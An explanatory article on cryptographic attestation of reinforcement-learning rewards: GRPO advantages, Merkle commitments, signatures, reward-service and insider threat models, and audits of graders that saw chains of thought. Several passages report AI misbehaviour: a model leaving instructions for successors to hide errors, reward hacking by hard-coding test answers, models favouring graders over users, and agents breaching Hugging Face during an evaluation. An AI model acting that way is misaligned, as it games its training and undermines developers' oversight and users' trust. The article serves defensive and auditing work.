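# Cryptographic attestation of the rewards used to train AI models

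## What it means to attest to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer, a grader gives the answer a number called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. The developer usually does all of this on its own machines. Reward attestation is evidence that lets another party check that a declared grader produced a particular reward from a declared prompt and answer. A fuller version also shows that the training algorithm then used the reward.

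The tools come from cryptography, and most are older than their use on AI. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) surveys them for each stage of an AI system's life, from collecting data to later removing it from a trained model. Balan, Learney and Wood knew of no working system that covered the whole chain. Their framework treats training as a single stage, and a reward is an intermediate result within that stage.

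An attestation provides evidence about whether someone computed a reward as declared. Even a flawless attestation doesn't show that the reward was good, meaning that it favoured the answers people wanted.

### One training step

A training step starts from a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The model being trained, called the policy model, writes several complete answers, called rollouts. A grader gives each rollout a reward. The training algorithm compares each reward with a baseline to get the rollout's advantage, which determines how strongly the weight update reinforces or discourages that rollout. The next step repeats the process with the slightly changed model.

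*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives the settings of one such run. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, which makes 512 rewards. To save time, the system generated 8,192 rollouts at once, split them at random into 16 batches and made one weight update per batch. By the sixteenth batch, the weights had changed fifteen times since the policy model generated the rollouts. The update formula accounts for this by multiplying each advantage by the rollout's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The formula also limits how much this ratio can affect a single update. A record that names the model but not the version of its weights doesn't give enough information to calculate the ratio.

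The advantages in that run came from Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method that DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second neural network to predict the baseline. GRPO takes the baseline from the other answers to the same prompt:

> advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) points out that this single number then applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout, so a correct final answer also reinforces everything else in it.

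If a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two of eight rollouts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Normalizing the rewards gives each correct rollout (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If one wrong answer also receives a 1, by mistake or by design, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to about 0.484.

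| Rollouts | Advantage with honest rewards | Advantage with one false reward |
|---|---|---|
| The two correct answers | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| The wrong answer with the false reward | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| The five other wrong answers | −0.58 | −0.77 |

One false reward changes all eight advantages. Training now reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the correct ones, whose advantages fall by about a quarter. The effect is larger on a prompt that the policy model never solves. If all eight rewards are 0, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. A single false 1 in that group gives its answer an advantage of about +2.65, the largest that eight rewards of 0 or 1 can produce.

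These figures use the standard deviation that divides by eight. Dividing by seven, the other common convention, would give +1.62 and −0.54 for the honest group, and the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not specify which to use. Some descriptions of GRPO, including the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), also include a small constant to stabilise the standard deviation. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites a growing number of variants that change the calculation in other ways. Anyone recomputing an advantage has to know which calculation the developer used.

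### Who or what does the grading

In the simplest case, the grader is an ordinary program. For mathematics, DeepSeek required the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and compared it with the known solution. For programming problems, it ran the code against tests. The reward was the sum of this correctness score and a score for correct formatting.

Grading programs can be elaborate. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) used a grader built on Dafny, a programming language with tools that try to prove that code meets its specification. Each batch had 16 prompts and 8 answers per prompt, so the grader ran Dafny up to 128 times per batch. In a case like this, the grader includes the proof tool and its settings as well as the script that turns the outcome into a number, because a new release of the tool could change a reward even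 if the script stayed the same.

For questions without a known solution, developers often use a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, using an earlier DeepSeek model to judge which answer was better. It trained another for safety on 106,000 labelled prompts and responses. A reward model's score depends on all of its weights, which the owner may want to keep secret.

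A person can also assign the reward directly, which leaves no computation to rerun. Cryptography can then offer little more than the person's signed statement that they read the answer and gave it a 4. The signature is evidence that they made this statement, but not of the judgement behind it.

A single training run can combine rewards from different graders. In its second reinforcement-learning stage, DeepSeek added together rule-based rewards, reward models' scores and a bonus for the share of words in the target language. An attestation to the total reward has to cover every one of these parts.

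### Two senses of "verifiable"

The field's terminology can mislead here. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training that replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer. Researchers first applied it to tasks such as mathematics and following precise instructions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes that stage of Tülu 3's training, which used about 10,000 prompts, as a precursor of today's reasoning models. "Verifiable" here means that a rule, a known solution or a set of tests decides the reward.

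Rewards can be verifiable in the RLVR sense even when outsiders cannot check that anyone applied the rule that defines them. For example, a company can train a model on school mathematics with a clear rule, on private servers, and publish nothing. Conversely, a reward model's score for a poem cannot be checked against a right answer, but with suitable evidence an outsider could confirm that a particular network, applied to a particular poem, returned 0.7.

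Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *VRMaaS*, their design for companies that sell reward-model scores as a service. They list RLVR among the methods for making a reward meaningful, but their own aim is to show that a returned score came from the declared model. A clear rule can still be a poor one. For example, in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a deliberately partial check gave correct and incorrect answers the same reward.

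That last title shows a second source of confusion. Papers on RLVR often call the grading program a verifier. In cryptography, the verifier is the party or algorithm that checks evidence about a computation, and the prover is the party that produces it. In a reward attestation, the prover would typically be the developer, and the verifier would be an auditor, customer or regulator.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

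A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, often 32 bytes long, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. A developer can publish the hash of a rollout and keep the rollout itself private. Anyone who later receives the rollout can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. The two will differ if even one character has been changed.

A plain hash fixes data but does not always hide it. If a record holds only a reward of 0 or 1, anyone can hash both possibilities and see which one matches. A commitment scheme prevents this, typically by mixing in a random secret. Balan and colleagues define such a scheme by two properties: the commitment reveals nothing about the data (hiding), and nobody can later open it to different data (binding). Liao and colleagues mix a random secret into their hashes of the prompt and the response to prevent this kind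 of guessing. They also use a nonce, a value meant to be used only once, to distinguish otherwise identical requests and prevent an old result from being passed off as a new one.

A training run needs commitments to thousands of records at a time, and a Merkle tree provides them efficiently. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies one for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. The tree is built by hashing every record, then hashing the results together in pairs, and repeating the pairing until one hash remains. This hash, the Merkle root, commits to the whole list and its order.

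If a developer puts the 8,192 rewards from one round of DeepSeek's rollouts into such a tree, the tree has thirteen levels above the individual records, because 8,192 is 2 to the power 13. To show that one reward is on the list, the prover provides that record and thirteen hashes, one for each level. The verifier hashes the record, combines the result with each of the thirteen hashes in turn, and compares the outcome with the published root. With 32-byte hashes, the proof takes 416 bytes, and the other 8,191 records stay private.

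If the developer keeps one growing log throughout the run, a similar proof between two roots can show that today's log contains all of last week's entries, unaltered and in the same order. By the bound Laurie and colleagues give, the proof for a log of a million rewards is a list of at most 21 hashes.

Membership in the tree shows only that a record is on the list behind this root. The reward in that record may still be false. A root also doesn't guarantee that only one list exists. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different people, and their specification leaves the remedy to other work. With rewards, an operator could give one root to the auditor and another to the training system, so the auditor needs a way to confirm that both worked from the same root.

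### What a signature proves

The most familiar cryptographic evidence is the digital signature. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that a message was signed with the secret key. *Digital Signatures*, an overview from the US standards institute NIST, lists two assurances, that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards.

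Neither assurance means that the message is true. If the developer's grading server signed a record of the prompt, the wrong answer from the example above and its reward of 1, the signature would be valid even if the server had run a more lenient grader than the declared one, or if an operator had typed in the 1 without running anything. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), from the web standards body W3C, makes the same point about signed digital documents, stating that the verifiability of a credential does not imply that its claims are true.

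Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, a signature still lets the recipient of signed data show a third party who signed it, so the signer cannot easily disown it later. If an auditor finds that the answer was wrong and the reward was 1, the developer cannot claim that someone else issued the record. But the auditor has to discover the error by other means, such as having someone run the grader again. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct while keeping its private inputs secret, and trusted hardware can sign a statement about the code it runs.

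### What the evidence has to fix

A sound proof of a computation can still mislead a verifier who does not know which computation it concerns. Liao and colleagues tested this on two very small models by presenting a generic proof that a neural network had produced a certain output in the wrong context. The check caught tampering with the proof or the output, but it accepted all six other substitutions: a different request, numerical configuration, model, checking program or order of proof steps, and an old result presented as new. When the researchers had the verifier check those items too, it rejected every attempt.

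They built the weak baseline themselves and acknowledge that a generic proof system could include the same items, so the experiment is not evidence that deployed systems fail in this way. It does illustrate that how strong a proof is and what it proves are separate matters. For a reward in a training run, a full statement would bind at least the following.

| Item | What a dishonest prover could do if the evidence left it open |
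|---|---|
| Prompt | Present a reward earned on an easier question |
| Rollout | Attach a good reward to a different answer |
| Policy version | Pass off another model's answer as the policy model's own |
| Grader version | Use a cheaper or more lenient grader |
| Numerical settings | Change the rounding or a tolerance until the score moves |
| Reward | Report a number other than the grader's output |
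| Time | Assemble a convenient record after the run has ended |
| Place in the run | Use a true reward twice, or in the wrong group |

The design by Liao and colleagues covers much of this list. It binds hashes of the prompt and response, a nonce, the reward model's weights, the numerical configuration and the reward. But it is meant for a scoring service rather than a training run, and its fields do not include a training step or a position in a batch. The request carries a policy identifier, but the paper does not define it as the version of the model that wrote the answer.

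How precisely an attestation dates the rewards depends partly on what the developer publishes and when. Publishing the root before the weight update fixes the rewards before anyone can see what the update did, whereas a root published a month later shows only that the list of rewards existed by then.

A reward's place in the run matters because GRPO scores each reward relative to the others in its group. In a group with two correct answers out of eight, a reward of 1 becomes an advantage of +1.73, but with seven correct answers it becomes +0.38. A prover who can move honest rewards between groups can therefore change what the model learns without falsifying any of them. Omitting rollouts has a similar effect, since a prover could generate 64 answers, keep the 16 that serve its purpose, and attest truthfully to each of those. Developers also discard rollouts for ordinary reasons. The Dafny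 run, for example, filtered the eight answers it sampled per prompt. An auditor would need a commitment to every rollout, including discarded ones, and to the rule used to discard them.

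## Who needs evidence about rewards, and what such evidence leaves out

A developer that trains a model for its own use, on machines it controls, has little reason to prove its rewards to anyone. Evidence becomes useful when one party computes a reward and another has to rely on it. This happens between a coordinator and the workers it pays for rollouts, between a developer and a company that sells scores, between a developer and its own staff and systems, and between a laboratory and its auditors. Each case involves a different incentive to cheat and requires different evidence to prevent it.

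### Paying strangers for rollouts

Rollouts are easy to generate in parallel, since each depends only on a prompt and the current weights. A coordinator can therefore pay anonymous workers to generate them on their own hardware, but it can't see what those machines do. If the workers also run the grader, the simplest fraud is to skip the work and report a reward of 1, which saves the cost of running a large policy model.

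How much a worker gains by reporting a false reward depends on the contract. A worker who is paid more for correct answers gains directly from falsely reporting a reward of 1. A worker who is paid a flat fee per rollout gains more by generating the answer with a smaller model or resubmitting an old answer, and may report the reward honestly. A saboteur isn't after the fee and can submit harmful rollouts that earn their rewards under the declared rule, so evidence about the reward would not catch them.

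The coordinator can take back the grading, which stops workers from inventing rewards and takes almost no computation for a mathematics problem with a known answer. But the workers then have reason for distrust, because their pay depends on a score they can't check. Liao and colleagues describe a marketplace of this sort, in which workers submit responses, a reward-model provider scores them and a settlement service pays accordingly. In a dispute, the settlement service can't rule out from the score alone that the provider ran a cheaper model or returned the result of another request.

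A coordinator in league with the provider could profit by understating rewards. It could record 0.4 for a response that scored 0.7, pay the worker less, and still train on the true score. An attestation bound to the worker's own response would expose this. It would not help a worker whose good response got a low score from an inaccurate reward model.

### Buying scores from a service

A developer that rents a reward model from another company sends the provider prompts and answers and receives scores. The provider pays for the computing, so it profits from any false score that is cheaper to produce than a true one. It could run a smaller model than the one it sells. Liao and colleagues tested their design on reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and a provider that sold scores from the largest but ran the smallest would do roughly an eighth of the arithmetic. The provider could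 also store the advertised model's parameters with fewer digits, which saves memory and shifts the scores a little, or return a score from an earlier request without computing anything.

The developer might not notice. Most scores from a smaller model would look plausible. If the provider returned one old score for all sixteen rollouts of a prompt, every GRPO advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt. This would look to the developer like a prompt whose answers were all equally good.

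The developer could check the scores by rerunning the grader, but the provider keeps the weights secret because they are what it sells. The developer can instead send test pairs for which it already knows the better answer. This would catch a careless cheat, but a careful one would try to recognise the tests and run the full model on them. Sending the same answer twice is an even weaker test, because a provider that replays old scores would pass it.

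Liao and colleagues' threat model also includes an intermediary that alters a result on its way to an auditor. A secure connection to the provider doesn't prevent this, because the auditor may receive the score months later from someone else. Portable evidence also helps an honest provider. If a customer blames the scores for a model that turned out badly, the provider can show which answers it scored and which model it used to score them.

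### Guarding a run against insiders, intruders and mistakes

Even within a single company, the people responsible for a training run depend on many others. An engineer under pressure to show progress could loosen a test. An intruder could reward a hidden behaviour, such as obeying anyone who types a certain phrase. The model in training might also tamper with the rewards if it works as an agent with access to the company's machines. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

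In all these cases, someone could gain by changing a reward and then altering the log to match. OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September 2026, recommended keeping agents' transcripts in tamper-proof form, for example in storage where data can be written once and never changed, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The stated aims were to investigate incidents reliably and to protect against accidental edits.

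Write-once storage protects a record only once it arrives. An attacker can still change the reward before it is stored, so that the log preserves a false value, or change it between the log and the training algorithm, so that training uses a different reward from the one recorded. Closing both gaps requires evidence produced by the grader's own machine at the moment of grading, and a check that the training algorithm received the same value.

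The best-documented failures, though, are accidents involving the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Developers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If a grader penalizes those signs, training may teach the model to leave them out, and developers lose the warning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes such accidents at Anthropic. A technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, and it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed chains of thought in under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training.

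Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that the mistake happened because many groups were probably building training tasks in parallel, any of them could make it, and nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks. In this account, no one lied about a reward. A signature on each reward would have been valid, because the graders did compute those numbers. A record of each grader's inputs would have shown the error to anyone who checked it.

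### An auditor's question: what did the graders see?

Auditors and regulators distrust more than a laboratory's individual scores. A laboratory that wants to release a model benefits from reassuring claims about its training that nobody can check. It can mislead auditors and regulators without forging a reward, by leaving problematic graders out of its account or by describing the training it intended instead of the training it ran.

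OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational. One of OpenAI's guidelines, according to The Indian Express, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. To check compliance, an auditor would need to establish that no automated grader saw the chain of thought during a particular run.

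In the post about Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought free of such pressure. OpenAI later disclosed that some of its graders had seen them too. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (rollouts, in this report's terms) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered the problem only after it built an automated system to detect such cases and scanned earlier training runs with it. So well-informed outsiders had believed a false claim about OpenAI's training, and for a time OpenAI did not know it was false either.

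Unlike an attestation of a single reward, an attestation of this claim would need, among other things, a complete list of the graders, including small programs that people don't usually think of as graders. For example, the bonus in *DeepSeek-R1* for words in the target language came from counting words in the chain of thought. The claim has to define "automated grader", because "no automated grader" would rule out this bonus if the term covers any program, but would allow it if the term covers only language models that judge answers.

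It would also need the exact input to every grader call, and evidence that a declared procedure produced that input by removing the reasoning from the full rollout. A proof can easily omit this step. In the design by Liao and colleagues, the proof starts from numbers that the reward model's first layers have already computed from the text, so it does not cover the conversion from raw text. Such a proof could be sound even if the reward model had received the whole chain of thought. Where a grader can open files or call tools, the evidence would also have to cover those routes, since the grader might be able to read the reasoning in a log.

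What the auditor wants to establish is that the reasoning made no difference to the reward:

> reward(prompt, reasoning A, answer) = reward(prompt, reasoning B, answer), for any A and B

Redwood Research suggests testing this directly. The tester takes random trajectories, changes only the chain of thought, reruns the reward function and checks whether the output changes by more than its ordinary random variation. An outside auditor could do the same, provided the reward function being tested is the one used in training. A commitment to the reward function's version, made during the training run, would let the auditor check that they match.

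The other suggestion is to read a random sample of grader inputs. Redwood Research thought that 100 samples would probably have caught the 8% error if the reader knew what to look for. The chance that n random samples contain at least one exposed input is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the exposed share. With 100 samples, this chance is over 99.9% when p is 8%, but it falls as p gets smaller.

| Share of inputs exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
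|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | about 30,000 |

These figures assume that the sample is random and that the laboratory cannot alter the records after learning which ones the auditor will read. Publishing a Merkle root over all grader inputs before the auditor picks the sample would secure the second condition. Errors can also cluster in certain types of task. A reader's comment under Redwood Research's post quotes a statement that the exposure was limited to computer-use tasks, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. If that is typical, an auditor would do better to read a few inputs from every type of task than to sample at random from the whole run.

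Developers care whether graders saw the reasoning because they want to be able to monitor the model, but even perfect evidence that the graders never saw it wouldn't show that they can. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases. It finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's ability to control what its chain of thought contains, which the researchers used as an imperfect proxy for how hard the model is to monitor. Redwood Research adds that rewarding only the visible answer has been observed to change the reasoning too. Its researchers suspect that Anthropic's models don't separate thinking from output very sharply and sometimes reason in the answer itself, which the grader is supposed to see.

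### What auditors and rules currently ask for

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence. The first is that training did not incentivise subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that align and control it or its successors. This claim about rewards is much harder to establish than whether graders saw the model's reasoning, because it depends on what the rewards favoured across the whole run.

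Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine that claim, among others. They will have access to the results of reinforcement-learning runs, with the available reasoning traces and rewards, according to UA.News, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical feasibility reasons, but it agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.

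This gives Apollo Research much more than a cryptographic proof would, because people who read rollouts can ask whether the rewards were sensible. But OpenAI supplies the records, so the assessors have to trust that they are complete and that the rewards in them are the ones used in training. Commitments published during the run would let the assessors check the records against something fixed earlier. They would not widen the assessors' access, and critics have mostly complained about the limits on that access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale warned the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding.

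The agreement also uses the word "attestation" in a different sense. Under terms that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. This kind of attestation proves only that OpenAI vouches for the statement. Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which include any limits it claims to place on what graders may see.

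Legal duties are mostly more general. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company addresses California's frontier AI act and the EU AI Act. The risk processes it describes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal use, whereas rewards are used earlier, during training. The EU act's list of technical documentation for general-purpose models does include training methods and what the model is designed to optimise for. A developer can satisfy that requirement by describing its graders, but the description does not show that those graders produced particular rewards.

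Other instruments provide for assessment without prescribing its form. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and that OpenAI said its agreements with assessors support its commitments under the accord. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes work on technical practices that could later inform formal standards, and says that the institute does not seek to mandate requirements. Rules based on the amount of computing used in training also lack proof of compliance. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) observes that enforcement of these rules rests on self-reporting, and proposes a way to verify whole training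 runs.

Courts may want such evidence before regulators do. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In a dispute about what happened during training, a log is weaker evidence if the defendant could have edited it.

### A faithful reward can still be a bad one

The main objection to reward attestation is that most problems with rewards arise in graders that run exactly as declared, which attestation would not detect. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not claim to show that a reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned. Attestation might even do harm if people take "verified reward" as a mark of quality.

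Graders that check mathematics or run tests sometimes reject correct answers (false negatives) or accept wrong ones (false positives). A grader might reject 0.5 because the answer key lists 1/2, or accept a faulty program because the tests don't include the input on which it fails. Suppose accepted answers receive a reward of 1 and rejected answers receive 0. If the grader rejects a share *n* of correct answers and accepts a share *f* of wrong ones, correct answers receive 1 − *n* on average and wrong ones receive *f*. The gap between them therefore shrinks from 1 to 1 − *n* − *f*. With 10% false negatives and 2% false positives, the gap is 0.88. If the errors are random, training still favours correct answers on average.

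Even with these error rates, most rewards can go to wrong answers on hard prompts. If only 1% of 10,000 rollouts are correct, the grader accepts 90 of the 100 correct answers and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so wrong answers get more than two thirds of the rewards. In GRPO, a group of eight wrong answers has about a 15% chance of containing at least one false positive. A single false positive gets the advantage of +2.65 calculated earlier, so training strongly encourages it. False negatives do the most damage on easy prompts. If all eight answers are correct and the grader rejects one, that answer gets −2.65 and training strongly discourages it, while the other seven get only +0.38 each.

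Unlike random errors, errors with a pattern teach the model something consistent. If a set of tests tries a function on only five inputs, a program that stores the five correct answers passes every time. When the policy model happens to write such a program, it gets a reward, which makes it more likely to write another. The grader's false-positive rate therefore depends on which answers the policy model produces, and training moves the model towards answers that the grader wrongly accepts. An error rate measured before training can badly understate the rate at the end.

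Developers call this reward hacking, and checks that a reward was computed faithfully cannot detect it. *CoT Monitoring* reports that as OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning, agents found hacks that were more complex and harder to detect. The only general remedy the company's researchers knew was to have people watch the agents for unintended behaviour, and the researchers thought this was unlikely to keep working as the agents' outputs grew more complex.

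Models can also learn to focus on the grader itself. According to Apollo Research, its joint work with OpenAI showed that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leadership has said it wants. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August 2026 that the agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

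Some grader errors may matter even though they are too small to measure. OpenAI tested whether seeing the chain of thought had swayed its graders by comparing their scores with those of graders that couldn't see it. Redwood Research's reviewer pointed out that graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so the comparison could not exclude an effect of 1%. The reviewer also described a hypothetical case in which the model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and the grader lowers the score only in those. Since 1.5% of all trajectories were affected, that comes to 15 in a million (the review gives a figure ten times larger, apparently by mistake). In a large enough run, even this might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer considered this kind of suppression unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%, and mostly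 agreed with OpenAI that the accident had done little damage.

### Labels from people

The difference between a faithful reward and a good one is especially large when the reward depends on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a reward model learns from their preferences. The labellers are often crowd workers whom the developer never meets. *Trustless Feedback* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes zero-knowledge proofs to preserve privacy and integrity in this setting. In principle, cryptography can show that a label came from a registered worker, that nobody changed it or counted it twice, and that the developer combined the labels by the declared rule, all without revealing who preferred what.

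Attestation can't show that a labeller's ratings were sincere. A labeller may click at random to finish sooner, or may read every answer carefully and then misreport to pull the model towards their own taste. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing RLHF methods give labellers an incentive to misreport strategically, and that one labeller who does so can push the result arbitrarily far from what would serve the labellers as a group.

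Suppose, for example, that five people say how formal a model should be, on a scale with no upper limit, and the developer takes the average. Their true preferences are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 9, which average 5.8. If the fifth person reports 25 instead of 9, the average becomes 9, which is what that person wanted. Every signature is still valid, the developer has used every label, and a proof that it computed the average correctly would pass verification.

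The median would have stayed at 5 whether the fifth person reported 9 or 25. Kleine Buening and colleagues build on the same idea in a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is a statistical estimate fitted to the data. Under certain assumptions about the data, the method comes close to removing the incentive to lie, and the policy it produces approaches the best one as the numbers of labellers and samples increase. But they also prove that, in the worst case, any method that fully removes the incentive must perform *k* times worse than the best policy, where *k* is the number of labellers.

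Attestation can help a little with this remedy. A rule that rewards honesty works only if the labellers believe that the developer will apply it. Evidence that the developer took the median, and didn't secretly switch to an average, would give them a reason to answer truthfully. This is one of the few cases where proving that a computation was done faithfully might improve the quality of the reward.

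### What a fixed grader makes possible

Defenders of attestation can reply that outsiders cannot criticise a grader without knowing which one was used. If a developer commits to the grader's exact version before training, an outsider with access to it can look for false positives, try edge cases that the tests miss, and publish what they find. The developer cannot then dismiss a flaw by saying that the real run used a better version, as it could without the commitment.

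A fixed grader version also helps after someone finds a fault in the grader. If each reward's record includes the grader version, the training step and the group, a search of the log finds every rollout that the faulty grader scored and every weight update that those scores influenced. OpenAI had to build a detection system and scan its old runs to learn which trajectories its graders had been shown too much of. With a record of each grader's inputs, OpenAI would still have had to think of the question, but it could have found the answer quickly and others could have confirmed it.

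Outsiders needed numbers of this sort in the OpenAI case and did not have them. Redwood Research's reviewer could not compare the amount of affected training with the amount known to damage a chain of thought, because OpenAI treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive. The reviewer could only guess that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, and found OpenAI's post reasonable for a reader who trusts the company but "absolutely not convincing" for one who assumes selective reporting. A zero-knowledge proof over a committed log could in principle show that the number of affected rollouts was below a stated limit without revealing the total. That would narrow the disagreement to whether the limit was low enough.

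The reply is convincing for graders that outsiders can inspect. But many developers will want to keep a reward model's weights private, and a commitment to a secret grader shows the public only that the grader hasn't changed, so a chosen auditor would have to inspect it. Tracing the faulty updates also doesn't undo them, because each later update started from weights that the earlier ones had changed. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a fault in one model's rewards can also affect a successor whose own reward log is clean.

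## Checking a reward by computing it again

The most direct way to check a reward is to compute it again. The developer publishes the grader, the prompt and the rollout, and anyone who doubts the reward runs the grader and compares the results. For this to work, the person checking needs all of the grader's inputs, and two honest runs have to give the same result, which happens less often than one might expect.

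### Getting the same result twice

A grader for mathematics problems usually takes the final answer from the rollout, puts it in a standard form and compares it with the known solution. It needs no random numbers and often finishes in milliseconds, but the standard form depends on the software. If one version of an algebra library can determine that √8 equals 2√2 and another cannot, the same rollout gets a reward of 1 on one machine and 0 on the other. The developer should therefore publish a software image (a file that contains the grader and every library it loads) and include the image's hash in each reward record.

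Results from graders that run tests are harder to reproduce, because these graders execute code that the policy model wrote. If the tests allow two seconds, a program that takes 1.9 seconds on the developer's server would pass there but fail on a slower or busier machine. A limit on the number of instructions gives more consistent results than a time limit. The program might also read the clock, depend on which of several threads finishes first, or download a file that later disappears. The grader can prevent these problems by supplying a fixed clock, allowing only one thread and blocking network access.

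Repeating a computation that uses random numbers requires a record of the seed, the starting value from which the program generates them. A developer who can choose the seed can try several until a faulty program passes. It's safer to derive the seed by a declared rule from something the developer has already committed to, such as the prompt.

A small change in the input can be mistaken for a fault in the machine. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, noticed that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When a set of tests ran past midnight, the model received different text, and outputs that would otherwise have matched differed between GPUs for up to 37.6% of prompts. A language model used as a grader could have the same problem.

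Proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs written in a formal language, come closest to an ideal grader. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small core program called the kernel checks the finished proof without randomness or rounding. The developer still has to fix the version of Lean, the version of its mathematical library, the exact statement to prove and the axioms that a proof may assume. If the axioms weren't restricted, a model could add a false one and prove anything. Lean also has to expand the model's short script into a complete proof, which can exceed a limit on computation. By default, this limit is set in memory allocations instead of seconds, so it doesn't depend on the machine's speed.

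Rerunning the declared kernel would repeat any bug in it. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents an independent checker for Lean and argues that ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a false proof. These bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer never considered that an error was possible. A second, separately written checker gives an auditor a chance of catching them.

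### Checking a sample

An auditor doesn't have to rerun every grader call. The earlier formula for finding exposed grader inputs also works for false rewards. If *f* is the share of false rewards and *k* is the number of random checks:

> detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| Share of false rewards | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
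| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

If a fraction *f* of the rewards are wrong, it takes about 3/*f* random checks to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Cankaya (2026) uses the same formula in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* and points out that the total number of records doesn't matter, provided it is much larger than the number of checks. So for the same *f*, 3,000 checks work as well for a billion rewards as for a million.

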